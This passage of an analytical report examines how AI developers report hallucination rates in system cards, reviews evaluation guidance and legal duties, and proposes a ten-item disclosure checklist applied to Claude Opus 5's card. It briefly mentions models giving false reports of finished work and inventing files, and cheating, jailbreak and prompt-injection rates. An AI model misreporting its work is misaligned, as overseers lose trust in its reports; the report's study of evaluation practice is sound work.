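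Two government documents cover automated tests more generally. NIST's draft, AI 800-2, is voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, customers and outside testers. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its guidance for outside evaluators. The network finished the guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

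The network calls preregistration best practice. By its definition, evaluators should write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model for testing. They should also keep the questions they use to adjust prompts and settings separate from those they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final result.

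That split works for a large test but not for a small one. A set of 100 questions, such as Anthropic's 100Q-Hard, would leave only 20 to 30 for the final result, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The network acknowledges that the number of questions left matters more than the percentage left.

| | Who should use it | When it applies | What it covers | Advance plan |
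|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers and testers of chemical and biological risks | When writing the report | 28 criteria | State whether score thresholds came before the test |
| PREP-Eval | Any evaluator, especially small and medium-sized teams | From planning to publication | Goals, design, plan, results and departures from the plan | Required |
| Evaluation Cards | Anyone who publishes or reads results | After publication | Five-part record with no compulsory fields | Left to other systems |
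| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who run automated benchmarks | From choosing a benchmark to reporting | Objectives, procedure and analysis | Define objectives first |
| Network guidance | Outside evaluators | From choosing a benchmark to fixing errors | Settings, graders, uncertainty and records | Recommended |

The network's guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover most jailbreak, prompt injection and cheating rates. UK AISI expects the network's next guidance to emphasize agents.

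Two shorter proposals add points that the others treat lightly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's list of minimum disclosures includes any conflict of interest (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry department). *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) recommends a procedure for challenging a published claim, in which the developer would name the team responsible for replies and publish its deadlines. Dhar and colleagues also filled in sample cards from existing reports, but they had nothing to enter under safety tests or outside risk assessments for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model.

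There is little evidence so far that developers follow any of these proposals. When Reuel and colleagues compared public documentation with their own format, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields filled in. Experts seem closer to agreeing on what developers should do. A consensus study in 2026 reportedly endorsed 27 of 32 proposed practices. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that reports should include uncertainty and describe each test separately, but they do not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

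### Legal duties

Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that adds detail. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, signatories' evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds under real conditions) and reproducibility.

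These requirements could correct some faults in system cards. A score from a misconfigured test lacks internal validity. A developer that tests a model on unusually hard conversations would need a further argument to make claims about ordinary use. But "systemic risk" refers to large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so an everyday hallucination rate probably falls outside the Code. A test could also meet all three standards without the public learning how many questions the model left unanswered.

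The United States relies on voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the government had not published them by early December. Because these standards concern internal controls, they will probably govern how companies manage risk and may not cover public reporting.

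### A ten-item checklist

None of these documents specifies exactly how to report a hallucination rate in a system card, so the checklist below is a new proposal. Several items come from the existing proposals. Each item on the checklist corrects a fault that has already made safety figures confusing or could hide a bad result.

| Item | What the developer reports | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|---|
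| 1. Failure and unit | What counts as a failure, and whether the unit is a claim, a response or a task | Tests with the same name count different things |
| 2. Primary metric | One or two main metrics, with proof that the choice came before the final run | A developer can emphasize whichever metric improved |
| 3. Counts | Numbers of correct, wrong, partly correct and abstained responses, plus blocked or failed runs | Different denominators turn the same answers into different rates |
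| 4. Questions | How the tester chose them, and which models' errors influenced the choice | A test made from one model's errors favours other models |
| 5. Settings | Tools, reasoning effort, instructions, safeguards and exact model version | Readers compare results from different conditions or models |
| 6. Grader | Who or what graded the answers, and how often people agreed on a random sample | Grading mistakes can hide or exaggerate progress |
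| 7. Intervals | Margins of error for each rate and for the difference between models | Chance can look like improvement |
| 8. Unreported tests | Tests run on the released model but left out of the card, with the reason | Selective publication |
| 9. Changes | A dated log with old and new figures, and old and new tests side by side for one release | A replacement test can hide a decline |
| 10. Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could stop publication | Readers can't judge conflicts of interest |

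A primary metric needs as much detail as a trial's primary outcome. For example, a developer could measure the share of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified that the launch version answers wrongly, and compare it with the previous model's share. The definition would specify that each model runs without tools and at its highest reasoning effort, and that the benchmark's standard grader marks the answers. The developer could publish this definition before the final run, or a hash of it if the details must stay secret. It could still report any other result, labelled as secondary.

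The counts a developer should report depend on the kind of test. For short questions, five numbers are enough to calculate all the common rates. For long answers, the developer should report the total number of claims and responses, how many claims were wrong, and how many responses had at least one wrong claim. For attacks, it should report the number of scenarios, the attempts allowed in each, and how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

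In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 may be no better. On larger tests, though, intervals can overlap even when the difference is probably real. Suppose two models answer 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their intervals, about 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, overlap slightly. But if the two results are independent, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The checklist therefore requires an interval for the difference as well as for each score.

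Developers run a huge number of small tests during training, and a complete list would help nobody. The list of unreported tests therefore covers only those run on the released version, with a line for each. The developer should also say how many versions of the model it scored on the primary metric, since the best of many can look good by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. Outsiders can't check that the list of tests is complete, but a developer that left one out would be making a false statement rather than just staying silent, and an auditor or employee could expose it.

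For item 10, Staufer and colleagues would also have testers state their expertise and whether anyone reviewed the report. These details are useful, but payment and control over publication matter more for judging bias.

### An entry for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is a good test of the checklist because its disclosures are better than most. The table applies the checklist to the card's claim that the model is more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more. Some of the missing details may be elsewhere in the card, but under STREAM's rules they would belong beside the result.

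| Item | What the card gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure and unit | A wrong answer to a factual question, counted per question | Nothing essential |
| 2. Primary metric | Net score comes first | Proof that Anthropic chose it before seeing the results |
| 3. Counts | A chart of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions | How the grader treated partly correct answers |
| 4. Questions | The public part of AA-Omniscience, covering 41 topics | Why 41, when the benchmark has 42 |
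| 5. Settings | No web search or supplied documents | Reasoning effort and exact instructions |
| 6. Grader | Not named | Its name and its agreement with people |
| 7. Intervals | None beside the headline | An interval for the change from Opus 4.8 |
| 8. Unreported tests | No list | Whether Anthropic also ran the factual tests it used in earlier cards |
| 9. Changes | The same benchmark as in earlier cards | Reasons for dropping the other factual tests, and results on them for one more release |
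| 10. Tester | Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself | Who ran this one |

The missing interval matters all the more because Anthropic's reported increases, 11% in accuracy and 6% in hallucination, are ambiguous. If they are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions and abstained 17 fewer times. If they are relative increases, the share of wrong answers might have risen only from 25% to 26.5%.

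Suppose that b is the share of questions that only the new model gets wrong, and c the share that only the old model gets wrong. The increase in wrong answers is b − c. For n questions, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

The public part of the benchmark's first version has 600 questions. Suppose both models answered every question once, and on 20% of the questions one model was wrong and the other was right. An increase of 6 percentage points would have an interval of about 2.5 to 9.5, so it would almost certainly be real. An increase of 1.5 points could easily be chance, because its interval would be about −2.1 to 5.1. The 20% is invented, but Anthropic could calculate the true figure from its saved answers.

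With the information available, an accurate headline would be:

When answering the public AA-Omniscience questions from memory, Claude Opus 5 abstained less often than Claude Opus 4.8, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

This version leaves out "overall" because the result comes from one benchmark, and "hallucinates" because the test can't detect invented files or false reports of finished work. It also explains why both figures rose. Anthropic could add the missing details (the three shares for each model, the interval for the increase in wrong answers, and the grader's agreement with people) and still keep it to a short paragraph.

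### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Rules for system cards create extra work, as do epistemic norms for research papers. For papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists documentation, preparing material for release, independent verification, and reviewing dangerous information. Developers also write system cards in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams may be testing a model at once under commercial deadlines. However, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they hope a template will save time.

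Most of the checklist requires little work, because a tester must already know the questions, settings and counts to calculate a rate. Software could fill in many of these fields, as Reuel and colleagues suggest. Checking the grader takes more time. If a person needs five minutes to check a short answer, 500 answers will take about 42 hours, and long conversations will take much longer. This is a small amount of work for a company that trains leading models, but it could be a burden for a university team or a small outside tester. Such testers could reasonably check fewer answers, as long as they report how many they checked.

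Secrecy is a stronger objection to full reporting when the tests measure dangerous abilities. Under STREAM, a developer can leave hazardous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The developer can also black out parts of an example test question. One of McCaslin and colleagues' examples hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but still shows that the question has four parts and is of about average difficulty.

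Hallucination tests seldom need this much protection. Their questions may have to stay private, and ISED recommends withholding a large share of test questions to keep them out of training data. But a developer can publish its definition of an error, its counts and its margins of error without revealing any questions, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit this information.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations it describes are badly flawed, and ISED fears that rigid templates will encourage gaming. Scoring the reports also takes judgment. Reed and colleagues usually had two people assess each test separately. They then met to settle disagreements, and in a few cases had to vote.

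*Epistemic Norms* audited eight influential alignment papers and scored them higher for keeping claims in proportion to the evidence than for full reporting or independent verification. This is a small piece of evidence that good research practices don't always occur together. Eight papers are too few to describe the field, and the audit measured visible practices rather than the quality of the research.

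Most items on the checklist call for numbers, names or dates, because specific questions make empty answers easier to spot. A developer could meet a vague requirement by writing "We validated our grader." If the checklist asks for the agreement rate, the developer has to write something like "People agreed with the grader on 470 of 500 randomly chosen answers," which readers can use and an auditor can check. Outsiders should also be able to challenge an entry, as Dhar and colleagues recommend, because a developer has less reason to be careful if nobody can demand a correction.

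### The items that would resolve most conflicts

Reporting four items in system cards would explain most of the conflicts between published figures: the failure measured and its unit, the counts, how the questions were chosen, and the settings. The table applies these items to some of the most confusing cases.

| Conflicting figures | Items that explain them |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86%, but GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor | All four |
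| GPT-5 Thinking has rates of 1% or less, 4.5% and 40% | Failure and unit, questions, settings |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini makes 65% or 29% fewer errors than o4-mini | Counts |
| GPT-5.5 improves on GPT-5.4 by 23% or by 3% | Failure and unit |
| MiniCPM5-1B has a rate of 1%, while the far more accurate Claude Fable 5 has about 63% | Counts |
| GPT-6 Astra fails two of OpenAI's tests of boundaries in 0% and 19% of cases | Failure and unit, questions |

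Readers can't tell from these four items whether a developer selected its most flattering result. To judge that, they need a primary metric named in advance and a list of unreported tests. Both are worth having, but they are harder to verify and depend more on the developer's honesty. Developers can include the four items in their next system cards without a registry, a regulator or a new test.

If a developer adds only one of them, it should be the counts, because readers can then calculate the rate they need instead of relying on the headline rate.
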